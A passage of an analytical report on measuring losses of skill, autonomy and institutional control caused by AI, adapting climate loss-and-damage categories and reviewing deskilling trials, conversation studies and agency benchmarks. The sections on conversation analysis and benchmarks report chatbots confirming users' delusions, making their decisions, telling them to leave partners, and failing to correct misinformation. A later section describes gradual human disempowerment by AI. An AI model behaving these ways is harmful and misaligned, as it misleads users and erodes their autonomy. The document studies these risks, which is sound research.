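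These counts measure how much researchers have written, not how much people have lost. The studies of Indigenous knowledge mostly described its uses, such as storing water and preserving food through cyclones and droughts in Fiji and Vanuatu. They did not show that it was disappearing. The same mistake is a risk with AI, since a hundred papers on the value of clinical judgement would not show that clinical judgement has declined.

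Some of the studies also found gains. Planned relocations in Fiji, Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands left some communities with more hope, dignity and control over their fate. AI can also give people more control. Someone who struggles to read official letters may gain control over their own affairs by using an assistant, but a register that recorded only what people delegate would count this as a loss.

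Puig considers the five headings more usable for public policy than the twenty, but they make agency harder to find. In Puig's version, self-determination and sovereignty come under human mobility and territory, and the ability to solve problems collectively comes under sense of place and social cohesion. This grouping is reasonable when people lose control of their lives because they have lost their land, but it would poorly suit the losses of office staff who stay in the same building and lose control to their software.

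### Matching climate categories to losses of agency

The climate headings therefore need adapting, and the table below is one attempt. The matches are inferences that neither climate researchers nor the compilers of AI registers have proposed.

| Climate category | Loss of agency | What carries over | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous and local knowledge | Working skill | People keep it by using it and pass it on by teaching | A changing climate can make the knowledge useless, whereas with AI the knowledge usually still works but people stop using it |
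| Identity | Occupational identity | People's sense of who they are depends on something they do | People often choose an occupation and can change it |
| Territory and self-determination | Institutional control | A group can lose the power to run its own affairs even if each member remains capable | The sea takes land without consent, whereas an institution usually signs a contract |
| No clean counterpart | Autonomy | The idea that people should direct their own lives | Climate change removes options, whereas AI can influence how people choose between them |

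The closest match is between local knowledge and skill. Its main weakness is that many losses of skill should be easier to reverse than losses of local knowledge. Puig describes a Shinto community at Lake Suwa in Japan that is gradually losing a ritual called Omiwatari, or "God's crossing", because the ritual needs ridges of ice that now rarely form on the lake. However well people remember the ritual, they cannot perform it without the ice. A doctor who has stopped reading scans unaided, by contrast, can still practise on old ones, because tumours look the same as before.

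Local knowledge also belongs to a particular community, while hospitals in many countries teach much the same way of reading a scan. A hospital that loses the skill can hire someone who learned it elsewhere, though this becomes harder as more hospitals adopt similar software.

Occupational identity is a looser match. The hospital study by Ehsan and colleagues offers some evidence that the loss is real. But most people have several sources of identity besides work, and a person who changes career at forty may be glad of it. The match is closer for occupations that people inherit or that a whole town shares, such as fishing or mining.

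Like the loss of territory, the loss of institutional control falls on a group. A housing office needs control over its ranking rules much as the people beside the River Semliki need jurisdiction over their land. But an office's control over its decisions is harder to map than land, which has borders that let surveyors measure how much has gone. The office also shares responsibility for its loss because of the contract, which it may be able to cancel.

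Autonomy fits none of the climate categories well because it concerns whose judgements and values people act on, as well as what they can do about their situation. Self-determination and the agency that displaced people lose are similar, but they concern only what people can do. An islander who has to leave home may have very little control over what happens next and still know exactly what she wants. Someone who leaves every choice to an assistant may have plenty of options without knowing which of them they want.

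The idea in the climate literature closest to lost agency is Serdeczny and colleagues' account of identity. They regard identity as a prerequisite for choosing freely between options because it gives people a sense of orientation. Their account covers people who lose that orientation when they lose a place or a community, but not a person who gradually adopts an adviser's views. An account of lost agency would need a new heading for autonomy, based on the AI literature and philosophy.

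### How AI registers file these losses

Public registers of AI risks and harms already have some relevant categories. The March 2026 version of *The AI risk repository* contains 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, and three of its subdomains bear on agency. The first, loss of human agency and autonomy, includes enfeeblement. The second, overreliance and unsafe use, covers people who trust or depend on AI too much, which can compromise their autonomy and weaken their social ties. The third, economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, covers AI systems that can produce art, writing, code or inventions and so destabilise economic and social systems that rely on people's work.

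These subdomains mix processes with losses, as the early climate lists did. Overreliance is a process, and enfeeblement is one of its possible results. A researcher could file the same doctor's case under either heading, depending on whether the report described the doctor's use of the software or loss of skill. Sorting cases by what has been lost would help here too.

Devaluation of effort is a separate kind of loss that the climate comparison could easily miss. Composers could keep their skills, autonomy and institutional control and still find that nobody wants music written by a person. They would have lost standing, which is closer to occupational identity than to any of these.

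The repository also classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them. About 21 per cent of the classified risks fall under "other", which covers unclear cases and interactions between the two. The researchers acknowledge that many risks come from such interactions and that the frameworks they collected rarely explain how. Deskilling is an example, because it can happen even when the software works as intended and the doctor uses it sensibly.

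A register based on reported events has a different weakness, which is that it can miss slow losses. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 1,500 incidents and issues from a public database, most of them known through media, research and legal reports. Its nine broad categories and 69 narrower ones include "autonomy/agency loss", and having a name for this loss in a scheme meant for the general public is useful. But the researchers deliberately concentrated on near-term risks and documented harms, and a slow loss may go on for years before there is an event to document. The combined label also doesn't list skill separately.

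The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents that has an entry on loss of skill. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medical and Knowledge Work*, from July 2026, covers research in Poland on medical staff who had used AI to help find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, and who detected fewer after losing access to the AI. The entry also covers reports that knowledge workers who rely too much on AI think less critically. It labels the case an "AI incident", with "workers" as the affected stakeholders and "psychological" as the type of harm.

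"Psychological" is an odd label for this loss because it suggests distress, and a doctor may feel perfectly well while becoming worse at finding adenomas. Other people depend on the skill that has declined. The entry does not list patients among the affected stakeholders, although its explanation mentions possible effects on health. The label also leaves out the hospital, which may have lost its means of checking the software. The entry does cover more than an effect on mood, since another tag connects the case with "democracy & human autonomy".

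The entry's summary and its explanation for the classification are both labelled "AI generated", and the OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's contents as its official view. The entry is therefore weak evidence of how the OECD understands deskilling, but it does show how easily a lost skill can end up under a heading meant for something else. A more useful record would list who lost what. The doctors lost some of their skill, their patients lost some protection when the AI is off, and the hospital may have lost a check on its software.

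### One job, several losses

Every scheme described so far separates non-economic losses from economic ones. Van Schie and colleagues (2024), in *Economic and non-economic loss and damage*, call this a false dichotomy. When drought killed the cattle of herding families in Burkina Faso, the families lost valuable assets but considered the other effects more important. A herdsman who loses his family's cattle is no longer independent and can feel ashamed. The harm to his identity can affect his mental health, which makes it harder for him to prepare for the next drought.

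Houses also matter to people for more than their monetary value. People who lost their homes in Australia's Black Summer wildfires talked about the money, but they put more emphasis on losing memories and a sense of safety. In Fiji, a relocation project provided a new site but ignored what people's old homes and customary land meant to them. Several years later, the residents were still deeply upset.

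A job also has both economic and non-economic value. A small-town bookkeeper who has done the accounts of local shops for twenty years earns an income from the work. It also keeps up her ability to spot a figure that looks wrong and leads shopkeepers to ask her for advice. If software takes over the accounts and she loses her job, redundancy pay can replace some of the income, but she will probably lose the skill and her standing among shopkeepers too. If her employer keeps her on at the same salary to approve the software's output, there is no economic loss to record, but her skill may still fade and shopkeepers may start asking the software for advice instead.

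Even the lost income is not a purely economic loss. Puig observes that in some cultures a harvest is tied to a man's ability to do his duty to his family, so money cannot fully replace it. Wages can have a similar meaning, so a person who receives the same amount as a benefit may not feel that anything has been put right.

The objection is strong against separate registers for economic and non-economic losses, because the bookkeeper would appear in both or, if she kept her salary, perhaps in neither. It is weaker against categories in general, because one entry could describe what happened to her and carry several labels, for income, skill and standing. Treating each label as a separate loss would risk counting the same harm twice. Puig accepts that the boundaries between categories are often blurry and advises assessors to settle them case by case, through an open process, and to record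 their decisions.

*Valuing a values-based approach for assessing loss and damage* draws on studies in Bangladesh and Fiji to recommend a bigger change, starting from what local people value instead of from predefined types of loss. An investigator who did this with the bookkeeper might hear about a loss that no list includes, such as the satisfaction of making the books balance. But entries from different workplaces would be hard to compare. A reasonable compromise is to ask people what they value first and attach the common labels afterwards.

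### Losses that cause other losses

The herdsman's case also shows how one loss can lead to another, which climate researchers call a cascade. Serdeczny and colleagues give the example of heavy flooding that causes people to migrate. Migration breaks up their social networks, and this makes the remaining community less secure. Cascades can also cross between economic and non-economic losses. In northern Bangladesh, floods in 2022 ruined much of the rice crop, and families could then no longer afford to receive guests properly or pay for their children's education. Less education may mean lower incomes later. After a landslide in Nepal, people's untreated psychological problems reduced their ability to work.

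Van Schie and colleagues use the term "catalysts" for losses that trigger many others, and argue that identifying them would help people with limited money decide what to protect first. Westoby, Clissold and colleagues use "loss risk multipliers" in much the same sense in *Cascading loss and loss risk multipliers amid a changing climate*. They surveyed 42 people who work on climate change and disasters in the Pacific, using twelve categories that included agency and identity. Some respondents refused to rank the categories because they thought all were connected. But losses of biodiversity, ecosystem services and land stood out as causes of further losses, since food, medicine, knowledge and ritual depend on them.

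The loss of agency most likely to trigger others is the loss of the skill needed to check AI software. Suppose an insurance company lets AI handle the simple claims on which its trainees used to learn. Few trainees become experienced assessors, and the existing assessors eventually retire. The remaining staff find it harder to judge difficult claims themselves, so they accept the software's output. Eventually the company cannot change how it decides claims without help from its supplier. The loss of skill has led to a loss of autonomy at work and then to a loss of institutional control.

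The physicist's self-doubt in Ehsan and colleagues' study is some evidence for the early steps. The full sequence is conjecture, and the order could be different. For instance, managers could give up control first, and staff could then lose their skills because nobody asked for their opinion. Van Schie and colleagues recommend studies that return to the same people over months or years, and similar studies of workplaces would be needed to find out which loss usually comes first.

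Responses to a loss can also cause further losses. After floods in Douala, Cameroon, officials announced that they would demolish most of the homes in the area at risk, so residents whose houses had survived the water stood to lose them anyway. An organisation could make a similar mistake with AI. If managers discover that tired or out-of-practice staff are missing the software's errors, they may decide that human checking is pointless and abolish it. This would save money but remove the last reason for anyone to keep up the skill.

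How much this matters depends on whether people can repair the losses. In the Pacific survey, 88.9 per cent of respondents considered loss of agency reparable, the highest figure for any category, compared with 41.7 per cent for biodiversity. Westoby and colleagues connect the result with Pacific Islanders' confidence that they can control their own destiny, but warn that a reparable loss can become more permanent as its effects spread. The survey was small and did not cover AI. Its respondents' optimism may not apply to agency lost to AI, because repairing a loss takes skill and judgement, which delegation can weaken. A village that has lost its reef can still organise the planting of mangroves, but an insurance company with no experienced assessors has to bring in outside expertise, possibly from the firm that sold it the software.

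## Measuring lost skill and autonomy in individuals

It takes at least two measurements to tell whether a skill has faded, or whether retraining has restored it. These can be in natural units instead of money. Natural units describe a thing in its own terms, such as the share of scans in which a doctor finds a tumour, or the number of staff who can do a job by hand. Researchers have begun to collect such figures for skill. They have measured autonomy less directly, by counting worrying conversations with chatbots and testing the chatbots themselves.

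The skill studies often cited together as evidence of deskilling support three separate findings: people sometimes get worse at a skill they had, learners sometimes never acquire it, and people sometimes try less hard when the tool is absent, although they could still do the job. The remedies differ. A doctor who has become worse at spotting tumours needs retraining, a trainee who never learned to spot them needs teaching, and a doctor who has stopped looking carefully may need only motivation.

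### Unaided detection in Polish clinics

The evidence for a decline in skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that installed AI detection software in late 2021. As part of a larger trial, the clinics then used the software on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations from the three months before installation with those from the AI-free days of the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.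 They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before installation and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards, when working without the software. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of six percentage points, though the data are compatible with a true fall anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 points.

The later group of patients was slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and included more men, which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. The adjustment may have missed other differences, because Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the clinics filled the free appointments with patients from the waiting list. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the camera,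 and a doctor who withdraws it faster sees less. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes the missing times and the likely remaining differences between patients, and adds that the Polish rates were low to begin with. Doctors in the United States now work to a target of 35 per cent, so the result may not apply to them.

Part of the fall could also be regression to the mean, the tendency for ordinary results to follow unusually good ones. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. But chance high rates at one or two clinics in the autumn would not explain why the rate fell at all four.

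The doctors found almost exactly as many advanced adenomas per examination after the software arrived as before, and they found cancer in eight examinations, compared with six before. These results give no sign that they missed more of the most dangerous growths, but with so few cancers, a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

The study also shows how much depends on the baseline, the state against which a loss is measured. With the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. That looks like an improvement over the 22.4 per cent they found on AI-free days in the same months, but not over the 28.4 per cent of the previous autumn, against which it is perhaps a slight decline. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors who worked without it for comparison had already grown used to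 it. Zhou thinks this is hard to support until someone checks, trial by trial, whether those doctors had used AI before. But a hospital that first measures its doctors' unaided performance a year after buying the software can no longer find out what it was before.

It is unclear whether the Polish doctors lost skill or made less effort. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that people who rely on such software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less while AI was marking the screen. A doctor could change in these ways without losing any skill. The clinics kept using the software throughout the second period, so doctors might have kept waiting for its markers even when it was off. None of the four clinics switched the software off for several months to see whether the detection rate recovered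 without any training. If it soon did, reduced effort would be the better explanation.

### The replies, and three years in Japan

In one of several letters to the journal about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the doctors may be reallocating their skill. Once a tool reliably spots growths, doctors practise spotting them less and can give more attention to tasks such as inspecting the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. That would be harmless as long as hospitals preserved the abilities needed when the software fails.

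The letter gives a sensible account of what could happen, but it goes too far in treating the Polish data as proof that it is happening. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure any skill that improved. In their reply, they called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

No one seems to have repeated the Polish study exactly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it the only direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians, but notes that seasonal variation or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the result. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the research on deskilling inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which doctors' unaided skill neither rose nor fell.

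The most substantial contrary evidence is from Japan, where *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital installed detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers matched 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it and found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of examinations before the software arrived kept improving even in the rooms without it, while those who had found fewer stayed about the same. In Poland, by contrast, detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had initially been highest.

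The Japanese study continued for twelve times as long as the Polish one after the AI software was installed, and it included 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). This makes it good evidence that years of working with AI do not necessarily erode a skill. The evidence that AI taught the better doctors anything is weaker, because the study compared examinations with and without the software rather than doctors who used it with doctors who never had. Good doctors might improve over three years of performing colonoscopies even without AI.

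*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, reports that doctors in the rooms without AI found significantly more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It suggests that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to tiny growths that matter little. The hospital did not assign patients at random, so the patients in the AI-free rooms may have been sicker. But if the software does distract doctors, the adenoma detection rate is a questionable unit of skill, because a doctor's rate could rise while the doctor became worse at preventing cancer.

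Another possible unit is the share of examinations that find at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's national endoscopy registry records this share, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* uses it as its measure. No single rate covers everything a good endoscopist does, so a record of skill should ideally include at least one figure for small growths and one for dangerous ones.

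### Skills that people never acquire

The Polish and Japanese doctors were experts before they saw the software, whereas learners may never get the practice that makes an expert.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomised trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers also prompted half to use an AI assistant. The engineers who had used AI then averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about what the task had taught them, while the others averaged 67 per cent. The gap was especially clear in questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill the engineers would need to check an assistant's work.

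Because the engineers were randomly assigned, we can reasonably attribute the gap to the assistant. But nobody in the trial lost a skill they already had. The engineers with the assistant only learned less from one exercise. The information scientist Kevin Crowston, quoted in Scientific American, describes such people as "borrowing skills from the AI". The trial was also small and covered one task, so we can't use it to estimate how much an engineer would fail to learn over a career.

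*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely how this happens, using puzzles in which people put six objects in order by following five logical rules. Participants solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, worked for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, and then solved more puzzles alone. In the middle period, one group had no AI. The other two could ask an AI for the correct position of an object, at a cost of 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other. Each point was worth money, and the AI was always right. The researchers analysed the results of 124 people.

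Every group improved. Objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive AI and 1.32 in the group with cheap AI. This order is what one would expect if help displaces learning, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between cheap AI and no AI passed only a lenient statistical test, which looked for an effect in one direction and accepted a higher risk of a false positive than most researchers do. In the final period, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the group that had used cheap AI took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI.

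Wu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of each person's underlying ability. After accounting for initial ability and independent effort, they found that the number of requests for help did not predict how much a person improved, but the time spent thinking before asking did. Participants chose how long to think, so this is a correlation, and keener participants may have both thought longer and learned more. Still, it is consistent with the trial of software engineers, where Wu and colleagues note that some ways of using the assistant kept people mentally engaged and preserved their learning.

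When Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the middle period of the experiment to predict their performance in the final period, they overestimated those who had asked for AI and underestimated those who had not. An employer who judges trainees by the work they produce with AI would make the same mistake.

### Giving up sooner

The clearest evidence of lower effort comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, people worked through twelve problems with fractions. Some participants had a chatbot that already had the answers, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". They then lost the chatbot without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting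 answers right, so skipping was a sign that they didn't want to make the effort.

People who had used the chatbot solved 57 per cent of the final problems and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. But the design was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people with a chatbot could solve three without knowing any arithmetic. More of the weakest participants therefore stayed in the AI group.

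The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone on easy fractions before the chatbot appeared. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the other group 77 per cent, so the gap shrank to six points. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the third experiment, which used reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76 per cent of the final questions correctly and the other group 89 per cent. The AI group skipped 8 per cent and the other group 1 per cent.

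Results varied widely with how people had used the chatbot. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. The 27 per cent who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had no chatbot. Those who had the chatbot but didn't use it solved the most, at 89 per cent. The groups had scored about the same on the first test, but people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for hints may have been more interested in fractions.

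Differences in practice and motivation probably both contributed to this result, and they are more plausible explanations than adults forgetting how to multiply fractions in a quarter of an hour. The people without a chatbot had just solved a dozen problems themselves, so they were better practised. People who had become used to instant answers may also have found ordinary arithmetic more tedious than before, which is one of the mechanisms Liu and colleagues propose. The skipped problems are evidence for this second explanation. Wu and colleagues paid for correct answers and found that people who had used cheap AI were just as accurate afterwards but took longer. A small payment may be enough to restore effort, though the two tasks differed in too many ways for this comparison to prove it.

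### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of taking the AI away. The table shows how long each group had used AI and when the unaided test took place. Some of the interpretations in the last column are narrower than the researchers' own.

| Study | Time with AI | Unaided test | What it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | About three months, on some days | AI-free days in the same months | Worse performance by experts, from less skill or less effort |
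| Okumura and colleagues | Three years, in some rooms | AI-free rooms in the same years | No decline, and improvement among the better doctors |
| Trial of 52 software engineers | One coding task | Quiz after the task | A skill not acquired |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 minutes | After a short break | A possibly smaller gain in a new skill |
| Liu and colleagues | 10–15 minutes | Immediately | Less effort, less practice, or both |

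None of the five shows a lasting loss, and none tested whether retraining brings a skill back. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects they found would persist for hours or days. They cite two other trials in education. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, school pupils who practised mathematics with a chatbot did worse later without it, although a version designed to tutor them partly prevented this. In Barcaui's trial, undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework showed lasting deficits. This comes closest to showing a durable effect, but the students had failed to retain new knowledge, which is different from an expert losing an old skill.

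In climate terms, nobody can yet say whether the Polish doctors suffered a loss or a damage, because that depends on whether their detection rate can recover. A careful entry for them would record that their performance is lower, the cause is uncertain and recovery is untested. Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on the Polish study, as saying there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

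To measure lost skill, Budzyń and colleagues propose randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in a random order. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule regular practice with the AI switched off, and to audit doctors' performance with and without it separately. If hospitals did both, the audits would show whether the practice worked. The main drawback is that some patients would be examined without the software, and those examinations may find fewer growths. Simulated examinations on recorded video would avoid this, though doctors might try harder in a test than in their ordinary work.

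### Counting conversations that could undermine autonomy

Autonomy has no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate. The largest body of data comes from Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025, so that researchers did not have to read private messages. The ratings were none, mild, moderate or severe, and on a test set they fell within one level of a human's rating more than 95 per cent of the time.

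They rated each conversation for its potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, the three parts of their definition of disempowerment. Distortion of beliefs is severe when, for example, the assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. Distortion of value judgements is severe when a user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance, and distortion of actions is severe when a user hands over decisions across many areas of life. In one common pattern, users asked for a romantic message, sent it word for word and came back for another.

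Severe cases were rare. The most common, distortion of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Rates varied greatly by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of potential reality distortion in that time.

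The researchers measured the potential for distortion because they could seldom see what a user believed or did afterwards. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of all conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent, as when users wrote that they regretted sending a message because "it wasn't me". They found no signs that value judgements had been distorted. These figures are probably too low, since a person who regrets taking advice may never tell the chatbot. Under the grades that Tschakert and colleagues applied to climate harms, most of the flagged conversations would count as autonomy at risk and only a few as autonomy damaged.

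Even an accurate count of harmful conversations would not show how many people were harmed. A thousand severe conversations might involve a thousand people once each or twenty people fifty times each, which would be far worse for each of the twenty. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell these cases apart because they examined each conversation separately. They did record signs of dependence, and some users said they could not make decisions alone or asked whether to shower or eat first. These remarks are closer to evidence of lost capacity, but the researchers treated dependence as making the three distortions more likely, not as a harm in itself.

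To look for a trend, they examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with at least moderate potential for distortion rose over the year, sharply around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. But the people who rate conversations are unusual, and they may have changed during the year. For example, as chatbots made fewer simple errors, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about them, which would have made troubled conversations a larger share of those rated. The rise is a reason to keep measuring, but it is not a reliable measure of how fast people are losing autonomy.

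Users approved of conversations with potential for distortion more often than conversations in general. Approval was well below average when people had acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it, but above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of autonomy, especially for the people who have been most thoroughly misled.

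### Testing assistants instead of people

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) instead tested how assistants behave. They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape the future wilfully by taking action. They used theories of agency to derive six ways an assistant can support it, then prompted an AI model to write 500 messages from imaginary users for each. A second AI model graded the replies of 25 assistants, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault.

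| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim among many true ones | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
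| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

The scores varied widely between companies and did not rise steadily as models improved. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. Some of its Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 per cent for maintaining social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models that followed scored between 12 and 24 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but a test that detects such a drop is still useful to a company or a regulator.

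But no real user takes part, so the scores can't show that anyone gained or lost agency. A student might learn nothing from an assistant that patiently asks questions, or might check every answer a blunt one gives. Sturgeon and colleagues accept this, and warn against using the benchmark as an objective measure of agency or a target for developers. They also concede that some users would reasonably prefer a lower-scoring assistant. An expert in a hurry, for example, may not want clarifying questions.

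The benchmark measures a possible cause of loss rather than the loss itself, as a tide gauge measures sea level rather than damage to a coastal village. Such a measure is useful if we know how the cause relates to the loss. There is weak evidence of a connection for one of the six behaviours, encouraging learning. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who asked for hints did better afterwards than those who asked for answers. A trial could test this connection by randomly giving learners assistants with high or low scores for encouraging learning, then testing the learners without them. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend trials of this kind.

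### People who feel more capable

Many people who use AI every day report gaining agency rather than losing it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025. The participants kept video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices, and the researchers interviewed twelve of them again later. Participants most often described a stronger sense of being able to shape their own lives.

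Some of the gains were concrete. A man in Singapore whose son has autism said he had not known what to ask the clinicians, but could now judge whether they knew their subject. A German flight attendant used AI to become a DJ. Such gains also kept people using the tools after they failed. An American business owner's chatbot said it would make her a presentation for investors, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her leave a religious cult and fulfil far more of her potential.

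The father in Singapore is a real example of someone gaining control, which a register limited to losses would miss. The gains were largest among people with unstable lives and little support, who most needed an adviser that was always available. They might also be the most at risk of becoming dependent on it.

The study can't show how large or durable the gains are. Beacock and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, say that some may be illusory, or short-term boosts that weaken later ability. They recruited only people who already used AI daily, which left out anyone who had tried it and given up in frustration. Several participants also had doubts. One American was delighted with the help he got in analysing data, but caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head. "You're getting dumb," he said. Few participants felt that AI gave them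 more influence over government, the labour market or technology itself.

The same event can count as a gain in one study and a warning sign in another. One of Beacock and colleagues' participants, an American working several jobs after losing a parent, called her chatbot her "big sister" and credited it with helping her to leave her partner. Sharma and colleagues might well have flagged her conversations, since the patterns that concern them include chatbots passing judgment on users' romantic partners and telling users to leave. The transcript would show how firmly the chatbot had advised her, and the interview shows that she was glad, but neither shows whether she would now find it easier or harder to make such a decision by herself.

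Finding that out would require something like the unaided test of skill. Researchers could ask people to work through a realistic dilemma without AI and explain their choice, then repeat the exercise with a similar dilemma a year later. None of these studies tried this, and the answers would be difficult to score. When Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to grade assistants' replies for their support of human agency, the graders agreed only weakly with one another, even though they had a written list of faults to look for. Judging whether a stranger's reasons are their own would be harder still.

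## Measuring lost control in organisations and public institutions

An organisation can lose control of what it does even when all its staff remain competent. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler it called a "tank", with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's pro-democracy movement. Staff had allegedly got the slogan by asking a generative AI tool for a rhyme. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed off without opening the attachments, nobody raised the date, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval.

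Presumably all seven knew what had happened in Gwangju, so testing them one by one, as researchers test doctors without AI, would have found nothing wrong. To reverse a bad decision, an organisation needs someone who can see that it is bad and who has the authority to change it, access to the records, enough time, and another way of getting the work done. Adding up individual skills covers only the ability to see that the decision is bad, and lacking any of the others can leave it in place. Conversely, an office with clear written rules and a few experienced supervisors can keep control even if most of its clerks know only their own part of the job.

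### How people could lose influence over a whole society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought to function, which gives whoever runs them a reason to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.

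Most people can buy coffee because they can earn money by doing useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product in the United States, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. If AI takes over the work, less money goes to workers, so companies have less reason to make what workers want, and strikes lose their force. A company that insists on close human oversight may be slower than its rivals and lose business to them. Even the expectation of automation can do damage, because people stop training for jobs they think AI will take, and employers stop paying for the training.

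Ideas have always needed people to spread them. This has limited the harm an idea can do, because ruinous ideologies tend to die out with the communities that adopt them. That limit disappears if AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed governments to become more inclusive. They contrast such governments with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers, and used AI for its policing and defence, would need its citizens even less and would have fewer human officers who could refuse an order.

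Losing influence in one of these areas makes it harder to keep in the others. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Attempts to restore influence in one area may also reduce it in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people can buy goods again, but they depend for that income on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

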